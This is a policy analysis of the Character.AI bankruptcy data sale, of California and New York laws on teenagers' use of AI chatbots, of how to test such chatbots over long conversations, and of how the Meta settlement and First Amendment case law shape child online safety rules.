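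Under the current terms, no accounts of users under 18 "or their associated data" will go to Smirks and Pangs, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). This improves on the first offer and meets part of the states' main demand, but it leaves four gaps.

The first is age, because a child who entered a false date of birth is recorded as an adult. If only 5% of the roughly 19 million accounts registered to adults belonged to minors, the buyer would receive the chats of about 950,000 minors. Someone who joined at 15 and is now 18 also has an adult account, which includes three years of chats written as a minor. The states proposed a better test, asking the court to protect chats that users wrote as minors, whatever their age now.

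The company also hasn't said what will happen to the data it keeps back. Deleting it all immediately could destroy evidence for cases like Kentucky's, but keeping it would leave millions of private chats with a company that had sold its business. A court could reduce both risks by appointing an outside custodian to hold the records until the lawsuits end and then delete them.

The sale also includes the AI models. Character Technologies says that it trains them on users' interactions, and Jones points out that deleting a chat does not remove what a model has learned from it. The states cited two cases in which the FTC made companies destroy models as well as data, one against WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) over an app for children and one against the photo app Everalbum. But in a bankruptcy, destroying the models would also destroy an asset that could help pay creditors. The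 company told the buyer that it had kept records of where its training data came from, and a judge might prefer to start with those.

The auction has a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, which would get the platform if the first sale fell through. The company's promise about under-18 accounts mentions only Smirks and Pangs.

### Could the judge block the data sale?

Under US bankruptcy law, if a company's privacy policy bars the sale of personal data, a court can approve a sale that conflicts with the policy only after appointing a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises on the sale's effects. The court also can't approve the sale if someone shows that it would break other laws, which explains why the states argued so hard that state law forbids it. The ombudsman, Lucy Thomson, took up the role on 18 November.

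The closest precedent favours the company. When the genetic testing firm 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, states wanted it to get each customer's express consent before selling any genetic data. The firm said this was impractical with 13 million customers. The court approved the sale, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. Several states had agreed not to oppose it if the buyer accepted safeguards, including a permanent right for customers to delete their data. On that precedent, the states are more likely to win deletion rights and limits on resale than a consent requirement.

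### What bankruptcy does to claims and safety duties

Filing for bankruptcy automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company over past events. The pause usually doesn't cover other defendants, such as the founders, or stop governments from enforcing their laws. Kentucky can therefore still seek an order against the company, but it would have to collect any money through the bankruptcy.

Character Technologies wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). This generally means the buyer gets the app without the old lawsuits, and people with claims have to share the sale money with other creditors. Suppose $20 million remains after the lawyers and secured lenders are paid, and the other creditors are owed $100 million. Each would get 20 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $5 million claim would receive $1 million.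 A family that has not yet sued has to file its claim by the court's deadline.

The new owner has to obey the laws that apply to the app, including state laws on companion chatbots, and would be liable for harm it causes itself. But an order Kentucky won against the old company would not automatically bind the new one.

The ban on open-ended chat for under-18s, Character.AI's most important safety measure, is less secure because the company adopted it voluntarily. Smirks and Pangs says it is committed to Character.AI's "high safety and privacy standards" but doesn't say which ones. It could start with no teenage accounts and admit teenagers a few months later, as long as it followed the law. Shannon could prevent this by making the ban a condition of the sale, which a court could enforce.

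## Setting safety standards for teenagers who use AI chatbots

Every chatbot company must decide whether to allow teenagers into open-ended chat. Whoever owns Character.AI in 2027 will have to decide whether to let them back in. A company that admits teenagers must also decide how to establish their ages, what its model may say to them, how it should respond if one of them mentions suicide, when to tell a parent, and how long a conversation can last. Until 2026, companies mostly decided these things themselves. California and New York have now put detailed rules into law, and the two states' rules differ on several of these questions.

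### Which laws apply, and to which chatbots

California's first chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems that give humanlike responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", according to Lisson, Feinstein and Floyd's *SB 243*. Companies must have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm, and tell users that the chatbot is artificial if they might think otherwise. Children get that notice every three hours, according to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*.

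Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much longer law in September, SB 1119, also called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose family sued OpenAI. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law in October that bans 12 "unsafe AI companion features" for under-18s. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse pointed out that companies had little time to prepare, since the law takes effect nine weeks after Hochul signed it.

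| Law | Status | Main duties start | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force | 1 January 2026 | Anyone injured by a violation |
| California SB 1119 | Signed 10 September 2026 | 1 July 2027 | Public prosecutors; children who suffer actual harm, or their parents |
| New York S 9051-B | Signed 28 October 2026 | 1 January 2027 | The attorney general |

SB 1119 may leave a six-month gap in some of California's protections for minors. The bill, as published in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), deletes SB 243's special duties towards users whom a company knows to be minors. The deletion has no delayed date, so it apparently takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties start on 1 July 2027. Between those dates, California would not require companies to show these users notices every three hours. The crisis protocol stays in force throughout.

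New York's law, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), covers any generative AI system that people can talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which clearly includes ChatGPT. ChatGPT probably fits California's definition too, since a general assistant can meet a user's social needs even if its maker designed it for homework. OpenAI also discussed California's SB 1119 as a law that would apply to ChatGPT.

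Clipwell's AI character chats with users about anything, so both laws cover it. New York exempts customer service bots only if they cannot discuss other topics. Clipwell could qualify for that exemption by replacing the character with a tool that only explains how the app works.

Companies have lobbied hard over these definitions. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that Google has helped write state chatbot laws while seeking exemptions for some of its key products. Search is a borderline case. Education Week reported that in July 2026 a media watchdog rated two of Google's AI search tools "Unacceptable" for children. However, a tool that summarises search results is harder to describe as a companion than an app that role-plays as a boyfriend.

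By August, state legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Ambrose, who works for a technology policy think tank, worries that companies will face conflicting state rules.

Federal legislators disagree about how to regulate minors' use of chatbots. The GUARD Act would bar minors from a broadly defined category of chatbots. The SAFE KIDS Act, which Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed in June, would instead set a framework for safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). A third bill, from Senators Kim and Husted, would require parental safeguards and prohibit romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce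 bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that when New York acted in late October, Congress was still doing little to regulate AI and President Trump had warned states not to regulate it.

### Admitting teenagers or keeping them out

Neither California nor New York prohibits companies from admitting minors. Character.AI chose to stop open-ended chats for under-18s. OpenAI admits users from age 13 but puts teenagers in a separate version, ChatGPT for Teens. Its protections are built in, and teenagers can't turn them off, according to O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*.

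California's SB 1119 requires much less of companies that bar children. They must establish users' ages and publish a description of how they do so, but they are exempt from its other main duties, including the risk assessment, time limits, advertising rules and audit. The exemption makes sense if a company really keeps children out. But a 14-year-old who gets in by claiming to be 20 uses a product with none of the protections California requires for children.

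A company that announces a ban on minors should therefore have to show how many it fails to keep out, but SB 1119 does not require this.

### Establishing a chatbot user's age

California's method for determining a user's age relies on the age signal that phones and computers will send to apps from January 2027. If there is no signal, the company uses the age determination required by SB 976, the state's law on addictive feeds. Nobody has to verify the age in the signal, and SB 1119 sets no maximum error rate.

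A company can also avoid checking users' ages by giving everyone the child protections, including the two-hour daily limit. It may then loosen the default settings only for people it actually knows to be adults. An adult who wants more than two hours a day would still have to prove their age, so this option suits a small, specialised chatbot better than one that people use all day at work.

New York is stricter, in that a company may take a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. It must offer more than one kind of age check, including at least one that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company. These rules are temporary. When the state's age assurance rules for social media feeds take effect on 25 January 2027, chatbot companies must use methods that those rules permit. The error limits for 16- and 17-year-olds would then apply to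 ChatGPT as well as TikTok.

The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version of the bill contained two conflicting standards. That version defined a protected minor as someone the company actually knew to be under 18, but also required the company to check every user's age before offering the restricted features. The final law kept both provisions. In practice, a company must either check every user's age or give everyone the restricted version, and not knowing a user's age is no defence.

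In January 2026, OpenAI began introducing a system on ChatGPT's consumer plans that infers users' ages from their accounts, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). Users get the teen version if the system estimates that they are under 18 or if they give an age between 13 and 17. The estimate catches some teenagers who lie about their age, which California's signal can't do alone. A company could use both and treat anyone as a minor if either the signal or the estimate indicates that they are under 18.

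### What the model may say or play

Most of the risk from a chatbot comes from its replies, so California and New York both regulate the replies that minors receive. California requires companies to take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of output or behaviour, while New York makes it unlawful to provide any feature that produces a banned output.

| Behaviour towards a minor | California, from July 2027 | New York, from January 2027 |
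|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be human or to have feelings | Company must try to prevent it | Banned |
| Romance | Company must try to prevent it | Claiming a personal relationship is banned |
| Sexual content | Company must try to prevent obscene and abusive material | Sexually explicit content is banned |
| Praise | Company must try to prevent excessive flattery | All flattery is banned |
| Personal opinions | No rule | Banned, even if the user asks |
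| Encouraging secrecy | Company must try to prevent it when it concerns parental controls or use | Banned |
| Asking unprompted about feelings | No rule | Banned if it goes beyond answering the user |

OpenAI voluntarily adopted some of the same limits in its Under-18 Principles, added to its published rules for model behaviour in December 2025. The principles apply to users aged 13 to 17, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). According to O'Leary, they bar ChatGPT from engaging in romance with these users, encouraging them to depend on it emotionally, or claiming to be sentient or a person. OpenAI can change the principles at any time, but a state could sue if the company's public description of them were false. Eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws in October 2026, alleging among other things that it had deceived adults, according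 to Levy.

New York's list would stop some harmless uses. The law bans output suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional character who is human or alive. If a history teacher asked her class to interview a chatbot playing Abraham Lincoln, the exercise would be illegal for a 15-year-old. So would practising French with a chatbot playing a waiter. The state exempts tools for research or technical assistance, but only if they can't respond on anything else.

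The ban on opinions is also broad. If a student asked which of two essay openings works better, the chatbot could not present its answer as a personal opinion, though it could probably say that the second opening introduces the argument sooner. The attorney general can write rules under the law, and an exception for supervised schoolwork would be a good place to start.

The two states also differ in how they treat occasional failures. A language model produces some unwanted replies however well its maker trains it. Suppose 100,000 minors in New York each get 20 replies a day from Clipwell's character, and one reply in 10,000 flatters the user. That is 200 flattering replies a day. New York's maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation, so if a court counted each reply separately, Clipwell could owe up to $5 million a day. A court might instead treat the faulty feature as one violation, because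 the law defines the banned items as features.

California's wording is more realistic because a company that tests and corrects its model can comply even if the model still gives a few bad replies. But companies can dispute what counts as "reasonable". A better rule would set a maximum failure rate for each serious category, as the Meta settlement does for age checks, and treat exceeding it as a violation, whatever the reason.

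### Responding to signs of suicide or self-harm

Under SB 1119, a chatbot that children are allowed to use must promptly refer a child to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline. The company's protocol must also reduce the risk that the chatbot promotes suicide or self-harm. New York's older AI companion law, Article 47, requires crisis detection and referral, according to the Rockland County Business Journal.

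California adds a duty for emergencies. If the company determines that there is a credible and imminent threat, it must take at least one of two steps:

- notify a parent, if the child's account is linked to the parent's and the notice would not put the child at risk of serious harm;
- give the child a quick way to connect directly to the 988 crisis line or an equivalent service.

Companies can comply with the crisis line alone, although *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that they would have to alert parents. Many companies would have to rely on the crisis line because most teenagers may never link their account to a parent's, as the low use of Instagram's parental supervision suggests.

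OpenAI notifies parents in high-risk situations if the family uses its parental controls. California requires a company that notifies a parent to tell the child as well, and to warn children with linked accounts in advance that this could happen. The warning is fair, but because of it, a teenager who has told nobody else about suicidal thoughts could stop telling the chatbot too, and then neither the parent nor a crisis line would hear about them.

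Offering only a crisis line is worse for a child in immediate danger than also notifying a parent, because a phone number is easy to ignore. A sensible standard would require the chatbot to provide the crisis line and notify a linked parent whenever the threat is imminent and the parent isn't part of the danger. For less urgent signs, such as a teenager saying he feels hopeless, the chatbot could offer the crisis line and encourage him to talk to an adult he trusts, without notifying his parents.

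Neither state's 2026 law requires a company to call an ambulance or the police. A company often doesn't know where a user is, and a mistaken call could send armed officers to a teenager who was writing a short story. The hardest case is a child who has no parent linked to their account and ignores the crisis line. A standard could require a trained person to review that child's conversations and decide whether to contact emergency services.

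If the company learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable, even if their accounts aren't linked. It must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years and can't delete the account during that time. This preserves evidence that a family might need in court, but it also keeps a teenager's very private messages on the company's servers, where a breach or bankruptcy could expose them.

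According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, companies must report each year from July 2027 how often they referred users to crisis services. The figure will be hard to interpret because a rise could mean that more users are in distress or that the chatbot has become better at detecting distress. To tell the difference, someone has to check a sample of conversations in which the chatbot made no referral.

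### Limiting long sessions and dependence

California's default limits on chatbot use are one hour per continuous session and two hours per day, and push notifications are off by default. Only a parent can change these settings, and parents can block a child under 16 from the chatbot altogether. If no parent has linked an account, the limits can't be changed.

California's daily limit is the same length as the one in the Meta settlement, but it suits a chatbot less well. Meta's limit exempts messages and long videos. California's doesn't exempt schoolwork, so a 17-year-old who spends two hours on a chemistry project with ChatGPT could lose access the night before a deadline. O'Leary reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT turn to it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. A standard could count personal conversation towards the limit and exempt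 a study mode restricted to schoolwork.

The session limit is easier to justify because some failures appear only after a long exchange. But the law doesn't define how long a break must last before a new session starts. If a teenager could return to the same conversation after one minute, the limit would achieve very little. Clipwell could require a 15-minute break and start the next session with a blank conversation.

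Both states also restrict memory, the chatbot's use of earlier conversations in later ones. Memory lets a chatbot ask how an exam went, which can make the chatbot feel like a friend. OpenAI argues that memory also makes ChatGPT safer by letting it recognise a worrying pattern over several days and apply its safeguards consistently.

California accommodates that argument. Memory must be off by default, except for information necessary for a child's safety. Users aged 16 and 17 can return to stored conversations if the company doesn't use those conversations to build a lasting profile. The company can also turn memory on by default for this age group if it has effective controls to stop memory from weakening its safety measures.

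New York bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health, well-being or personal life if the minor gave it more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session. The law makes no exception for safety. If a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she has thought about suicide, and on Tuesday asks how many painkillers are in a packet, the safest response depends on what she said on Monday, which the law appears to bar the chatbot from using. The attorney general should correct this by rule before January, if the law allows it.

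Other California rules address dependence. Companies must try to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, claiming a unique understanding of the child, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. These rules target chatbot behaviour that makes a companion app hard to leave, which a time limit alone doesn't change.

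### Testing more than the first reply

From July 2027, a company that lets children in California use its companion chatbots must assess the risks before it releases a new or substantially modified one. It must describe how it evaluated each kind of harm and, if it relied only on public benchmarks, explain why. The law doesn't require the company to simulate a long conversation with a teenager.

That omission matters because, according to an argument published by Tech Policy Press, the danger in several harmful exchanges came from sustained, emotional conversations in which safeguards held at first and later failed. A tester who asks 1,000 separate questions would miss this decline. Even if safeguards don't weaken, the chance of at least one harmful reply rises with the number of replies, as this calculation shows. It assumes that each reply has the same, independent chance of being harmful.

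| Chance that one reply is harmful | At least one in 10 replies | At least one in 100 replies | At least one in 300 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |

A chatbot whose replies are safe 99.9% of the time would give at least one harmful reply in about a quarter of conversations with 300 replies. The share would be higher if its safeguards weakened as the conversation went on.

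A useful test for Clipwell would involve several invented teenagers, such as a lonely 13-year-old, a 16-year-old with an eating disorder, and a 15-year-old who wants the character to be her boyfriend. Testers would run at least 100 conversations for each teenager, each 300 replies long, and people who don't work for Clipwell would judge the results. The report should give the share of conversations with a serious failure by the 10th, 100th and 300th reply. Clipwell should repeat the test whenever it changes the underlying model, because an update can alter the character's behaviour even if its instructions stay the same.

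SB 1119 also requires independent audits every two years, but the first are not due until 1 January 2029. A company must commission an extra audit before a major update only if its own risk assessment finds that the update increases the danger to children, which gives the company a reason to find no increase.

Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. The exemption probably covers most dedicated companion apps, including Character.AI. It spares small companies a large expense, but apps designed for emotional relationships may go unaudited for years while general assistants are audited.

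### Which social media terms carry over

The Meta settlement won't fill these gaps. Products whose primary function is AI chat can't be added to its list of rival apps, so ChatGPT can't affect whether Meta has to adopt stricter limits. Yet slightly more teenagers in the Pew survey had used ChatGPT than Snapchat, which is on the list. The settlement also doesn't account for the fact that teenagers locked out of Instagram can spend the rest of the evening with a chatbot.

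| Term in the Meta settlement | Does it suit a chatbot? |
|---|---|
| Age checks with error limits | Yes; New York will apply its limits, but California has none for chatbots |
| Daily time limit | Partly, because it also restricts schoolwork |
| Pauses during use | Yes, especially if the conversation starts afresh afterwards |
| No notifications during school or at night | Yes; California turns them off all day |
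| Independent audit | Yes, if auditors test long conversations |
| Notices to parents | For emergencies, but routine reports could expose private conversations |
| Hidden like counts | No, because other users don't rate the teenager |
| Chronological feed and autoplay setting | No, unless the app also has a feed |

California's legislature passed separate laws on chatbots and social media. Newsom signed the chatbot law, SB 1119, on the same day as the social media law, which requires platforms either to stop offering features such as infinite scroll and autoplay to under-16s or to bar under-16s altogether, Lecher reported. OpenAI welcomed the distinction, writing in its letter to the governor that "AI is not social media". Connecticut instead added chatbot provisions to a bill meant to combat "youth social media addiction", according to Tech Policy Press.

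The distinction is useful for drafting, but it also serves OpenAI, which wants to avoid the rules that legislators are imposing on feeds. An assistant that sends reminders, flatters its users and remembers their worries can hold a teenager's attention too. Clipwell has both a feed and a chatbot, so it needs both sets of rules. It should also count time with the character separately, or a teenager who has used up her hours on videos could continue with the character.

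Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser called chatbots "a comparable concern" on the day of the Meta settlement, according to *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement* (Whitford and Miller, 2026).

### A ban or restricted access?

Common Sense Media has argued since April 2025 that nobody under 18 should use apps designed for companionship. "Social AI companions are not safe for kids," its chief executive, James Steyer, said in Axios' *Mixed messages on AI for teens* (2025). An American Psychological Association advisory quoted by Education Week said that adolescents may struggle to tell a chatbot's simulated empathy from human understanding, and that they are less likely than adults to question its accuracy and intent. The association asked for protective design and better teaching about AI.

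In 2025 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have restricted minors' access to companion chatbots more severely. According to MEXC, he argued that keeping AI tools from young people entirely would not prepare them for a world in which AI is everywhere. Common Sense Media then modeled a ballot measure on the vetoed bill, and OpenAI responded with its own.

OpenAI's proposed ballot measure largely reflected existing law, while Common Sense Media's rival measure included new bans on children using some AI systems, according to CalMatters (2026). On 9 January 2026 the two organisations merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said the act would require age assurance, give parents control over their children's use, and prevent manipulation through emotional dependence or simulated romance. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws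 scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that other safety groups said the act would shield technology companies from accountability.

The legislature addressed many of the same issues in SB 1119, which OpenAI supported, and chose to restrict access rather than ban it. Late amendments narrowed the situations in which families could sue, according to a Politico report cited by Gizmodo. Under the final text, a child can sue for emotional harm only if the distress is serious. SB 243 was more favorable to plaintiffs because it entitled an injured person to at least $1,000 per violation.

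The best argument against a ban is that it would cover the wrong conversations, because a teenager can become attached to a general assistant as easily as to a companion app, and a long conversation can go wrong in either. The article in Tech Policy Press makes this point against the GUARD Act and proposes that laws should regulate what a system does deep within a conversation, regardless of how an app store classifies it. Ambrose also opposes blanket bans, as well as age verification, and prefers transparency, targeted safeguards and better parental controls.

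That argument counts against a ban alone, but it doesn't show that a 14-year-old should have access to an app that plays a romantic partner. Restrictions can make a homework assistant safer without removing its main use, but an app that sells a simulated relationship would lose its purpose if it complied with California's rules on romance, dependence and claims of special understanding. Strictly enforcing those rules for minors would therefore come close to banning such apps for them.

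A ban limited to dedicated companion apps would also affect relatively few teenagers, because far more use general assistants. Some companion app users may find comfort in the apps, and nobody has good evidence on how many are better or worse off for using them. Under a ban, they could still use general assistants, which can answer questions about loneliness and refer them to a person who can help.

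The best combination is therefore to bar minors from products built around simulated romance or friendship, and to let them use general assistants that testing shows stay within set limits on behaviour. The ban should define the barred products by what they do, or companies will relabel companion chatbots as assistants. It also needs age checks that do more than read a date of birth from a phone. Clipwell's character exists only to keep users company, so Clipwell should turn it off for teenagers and offer them a help tool that answers questions about the app.

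## Choosing between a code, a settlement and a statute

If Clipwell turns off its chatbot for teenagers, it can turn it back on the next day. A statute or settlement would make the decision last longer but would take longer to produce. A default night block illustrates these differences because any of the four kinds of rule could include one. In this example, the block closes feeds to teen users from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts it.

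### One night block, made four ways

Clipwell could adopt the block voluntarily within days, and no teenager could challenge it under the First Amendment. Clipwell could also drop the block as soon as viewing figures fell. A state could sue for deception if the company kept advertising a block it had removed.

A legally backed code needs a statute first. In Britain, Ofcom would draft the measure, consult the public and send it through the minister to Parliament. A company that disliked the block could look for another way to meet the same duty, or ask a court whether Ofcom had exceeded its powers. Ofcom could later move the block's start time to 11 p.m. by amending the code.

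To put the block in a statute, an American state would need a bill, votes in the legislature and the governor's signature. A trade association would probably sue before the law took effect. Changing the hours would usually take another bill.

In a settlement, lawyers for the states and the company negotiate the block in private and a judge approves it. The company can't later argue that a legislature would have lacked the power to impose it. To change the hours, the two sides have to agree or persuade the court to modify its order.

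| | Voluntary code | Legally backed code | Statute | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days | Months or years, once a statute exists | 39 months for New York's feed law | 40 months for Meta's night block |
| Coverage | Companies that adopt it | Every company under the code | Every company that fits the definitions | The company that signs, in the states that sign |
| Precision | As exact as the company chooses | High, and the regulator can update it | Often general, with details left to a regulator | High, down to an exemption for 22-minute videos |
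| Public participation | None required | Consultation | Hearings, votes and elections | None required in the Meta case |
| Durability | Until the company changes it | Until the regulator amends it | Until repeal or a court ruling | Until the agreed term ends |
| Remedies | A deception suit over a false promise | Regulator's orders and penalties | Penalties, sometimes private lawsuits | Court orders and contempt |

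The speed figures measure the time from the first formal step to the date the rule takes effect. New York legislators introduced the SAFE for Kids Act in October 2023, the same month the states filed their federal lawsuit against Meta. New York's feed restrictions start in late January 2027, and Meta's night block is due about a month later. The settlement therefore takes about as long as the statute, and looks fast only when measured from the day Meta signed.

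### Three tests for laws that affect speech

The First Amendment explains much of the difference between a statute and a settlement. Courts apply one of three tests to a law that restricts speech, and the choice of test often decides the case. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) describes all three tests.

| Test | When it applies | What the law must do |
|---|---|---|
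| Strict scrutiny | It targets protected speech because of its content | Use the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling interest |
| Intermediate scrutiny | It ignores content, or burdens protected speech only incidentally | Advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary |
| Rational basis | It restricts only unprotected speech, such as obscenity | Have some conceivable rational basis |

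A night block closes the feed regardless of what the posts are about, so a state would argue for intermediate scrutiny. Exempting news or sports apps would weaken that argument, because a judge could then find that the law depended on content.

*Paxton* concerned a Texas law for websites on which more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. Visitors have to prove that they are at least 18. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for six of the nine justices, upheld the law in four steps:

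1. A state may keep minors away from material that is obscene for them, even though adults have a right to see it.
2. The power to set an age limit includes the power to ask for proof of age, as shops do for alcohol. A website needs such proof more than a shop does, because it can't look at the customer.
3. Adults therefore have no right to see this material without proving their age, and the burden on them is only incidental.
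4. An incidental burden calls for intermediate scrutiny. Texas passed that test because protecting children from sexual material is an important interest and its methods of checking age were already common.

The Court had applied strict scrutiny to two earlier federal laws on sexual material online, but Thomas said they differed from the Texas law because they were bans that also affected adults. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that the Texas law also called for strict scrutiny because it burdens speech that adults have a right to see, based on the speech's content. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticised the majority for judging burdens on speech more leniently than bans.

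The ruling helps teen safety laws less than its result suggests, because its first step concerns only sexual material. Thomas wrote that nobody could read the Texas law as covering even a PG-13 or R-rated film. Most Instagram posts are far milder, and minors generally have a right to see them. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI, 2025) stressed how narrow the ruling is while the Court was considering a Mississippi social media law. A state that wants age checks for ordinary posts needs another argument, usually about what the platform's design does to children.

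### How teen safety laws have done on appeal

Roll Call's *Kids online safety push faces First Amendment hurdles* (July 2026) reported that courts have often struck down state child-safety laws on free-speech grounds. But higher courts have recently sided with the states more often.

| Court and date | Law | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court, August 2025 | Mississippi: age checks and parental consent | State may enforce it during the case |
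| Ninth Circuit, September 2025 | California: limits on addictive feeds | Most of it may take effect |
| Eleventh Circuit, November 2025 | Florida: no accounts for under-14s on certain platforms | State may enforce it during the case |
| Ninth Circuit, March 2026 | California: design code | Court narrowed the order blocking it |
| Sixth Circuit, June 2026 | Ohio: parental consent for under-16s | Court restored the law |
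| Supreme Court, July 2026 | Texas: parental consent for most app downloads | State may enforce it during the case |
| Fifth Circuit, July 2026 | Texas: duty to monitor and filter content | Still blocked |
| Eleventh Circuit, October 2026 | Georgia: limits on access for under-16s | Court rejected NetChoice's challenge |

Several of these results are provisional. The Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its law for now, and no justice dissented, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional (Bloomberg Government, *Supreme Court Allows Social Media Age Check Law for Now*, 2025). *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores* (Totenberg and Martin, 2026) likewise describes an order that lasts while the lawsuits continue.

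The Ohio ruling gives states the most useful reasoning. ABA Journal's *Ohio restrictions on kids' use of social media restored by court* quotes Judge Eric Clay, who called the parental consent requirement "a marginal burden" aimed at children agreeing to a platform's terms unsupervised. This makes the law look like a rule about contracts, which states have long restricted for minors. Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Revives Ohio's Social Media Limits for Minors* (2026) reports that NetChoice also lost because it was not the right party to assert children's rights. In October, NetChoice previewed a petition to the Supreme Court, arguing that the law restricts "massive quantities" of protected speech (MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026)).

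A trial judge had blocked Florida's law, but an Eleventh Circuit panel voted two to one to let the state enforce it, as Washington County News reported. The majority reasoned that the law only stops children from opening accounts on platforms with addictive features. Judge Robin Rosenbaum replied that the law "effectively prohibits many minors from speaking at all", according to MediaPost's *Florida Can Enforce Social Media Restrictions*. She had a point, since a 13-year-old without an account may be able to watch some videos but can't post one. By mid-October 2026, the court had also rejected NetChoice's challenge to Georgia's law, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026).

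How a law is challenged also matters. NetChoice usually asks courts to block a whole law before the state has enforced it, which lawyers call a facial challenge. To succeed, it must show that the law's unconstitutional uses greatly outweigh its lawful ones. NetChoice argued that California's design code would turn companies into censors, but the Ninth Circuit thought this facial challenge was unlikely to succeed (GigaLaw's *Appeals Court Lifts Injunction Against California Social Media Law*). A company could still object later to a particular use of the code. The group had previously won challenges to age-verification laws around the country (Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice's Internet Law Win Hits Roadblock*, 2026).

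States have done worse in court when they regulate what users see. The Ninth Circuit rejected most of NetChoice's claims against California's feeds law, which NetChoice had argued was vague and overbroad, according to Reuters' *California limits on 'addictive' social media feeds for children largely upheld* (2025). But the judges blocked the default that hides like counts because the state had less restrictive ways to protect minors' mental health, such as the voluntary content filters mentioned in JURIST's *US federal court upholds California social media youth protection law* (2025). Texas's duty to monitor and filter content failed because it conflicts with Section 230, according to Mealey's *Split 5th Circuit Affirms One Injunction, Vacates Another* (2026).

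No appeals court in the table ruled on a night block. A law imposing one that parents could lift would have a reasonable chance in Ohio under Clay's reasoning. It would probably fail for now in Virginia, where a trial judge halted a one-hour daily limit even though parents could change it.

### Why Meta's consent makes a difference

A settlement can bind a company even where a court has blocked a state's law. Virginia can't enforce its one-hour limit against Meta while the injunction protects NetChoice's members. But the state also joined the Meta settlement, so Meta must give teenagers there a two-hour limit and a night block. Similarly, the Ninth Circuit blocked California's law on like counts, but Meta has to hide them from Californian teenagers because it agreed to.

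By signing, Meta waived its own constitutional challenges to the terms. A consent judgment can also require more than a court could order after a trial, as the Supreme Court held in 1986 in a case about promotions in Cleveland's fire department. The judge still has to find the deal fair and lawful. According to State attorneys general and Meta, she should also consider whether the deal falls within the general scope of the lawsuit and furthers the aims of the laws the suit is based on.

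Some critics overstate what the states gained by settling. Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*, quotes Mike Masnick's view that a legislature could not have mandated most of the features "without running straight into the First Amendment". Most of them would certainly be challenged in court, but appeals judges have let California restrict personalised feeds and require private accounts by default, and Ohio can require parental consent. The evidence best supports Masnick's view on like counts and daily time limits.

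### Users had no part in the deal

Meta agreed to the settlement, but that doesn't resolve the objection that users also have rights. Kosseff, a lawyer at The Future of Free Speech, argues that Meta cannot waive the rights of millions of users. He calls the settlement "jawboning", meaning that officials press a company to restrict speech they could not restrict themselves. He relies on a unanimous 2024 Supreme Court decision about a New York regulator accused of threatening financial companies that did business with the National Rifle Association. Under that decision, officials may try to persuade a company but may not use state power to suppress speech. Kosseff argues that Meta's potential liability of up to $1.4 trillion was also a form of pressure.

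He is particularly concerned about the content terms. Meta is free to limit posts about drugs or eating disorders, but the settlement requires it to do so. The terms also cover gambling and "risky stunts", which teenagers can legally read about.

The states' closest answer is in the joint motion, where they and Meta wrote that experienced lawyers had negotiated at arm's length and that the terms directly address the alleged violations. The judgment records that nobody signed under duress. The states can add that Meta could have introduced all of these limits on its own, without asking users. A public lawsuit, with a judge and a right of appeal, also gives a company far more protection than a regulator's private threat.

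This is a good answer to the claim that the states coerced Meta, but it has little to do with users. The motion doesn't mention the First Amendment, and the judge approved the deal on the day the parties filed it, so outsiders had no real chance to object. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jackson it was unclear whether even users whose speech the settlement restricts have any legal recourse.

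A teenager who sued would have some arguments. In the Cleveland case, the Supreme Court also said that parties to a settlement can't dispose of an outsider's claims or impose duties on that person without consent. In 2024, the Court rejected a suit over federal pressure on platforms, mainly because users couldn't link the removal of their posts to that pressure. The teenager could prove that link more easily, because a court order requires the restrictions. But the teenager would still have to persuade a judge that a limit Meta agreed to is the government's act.

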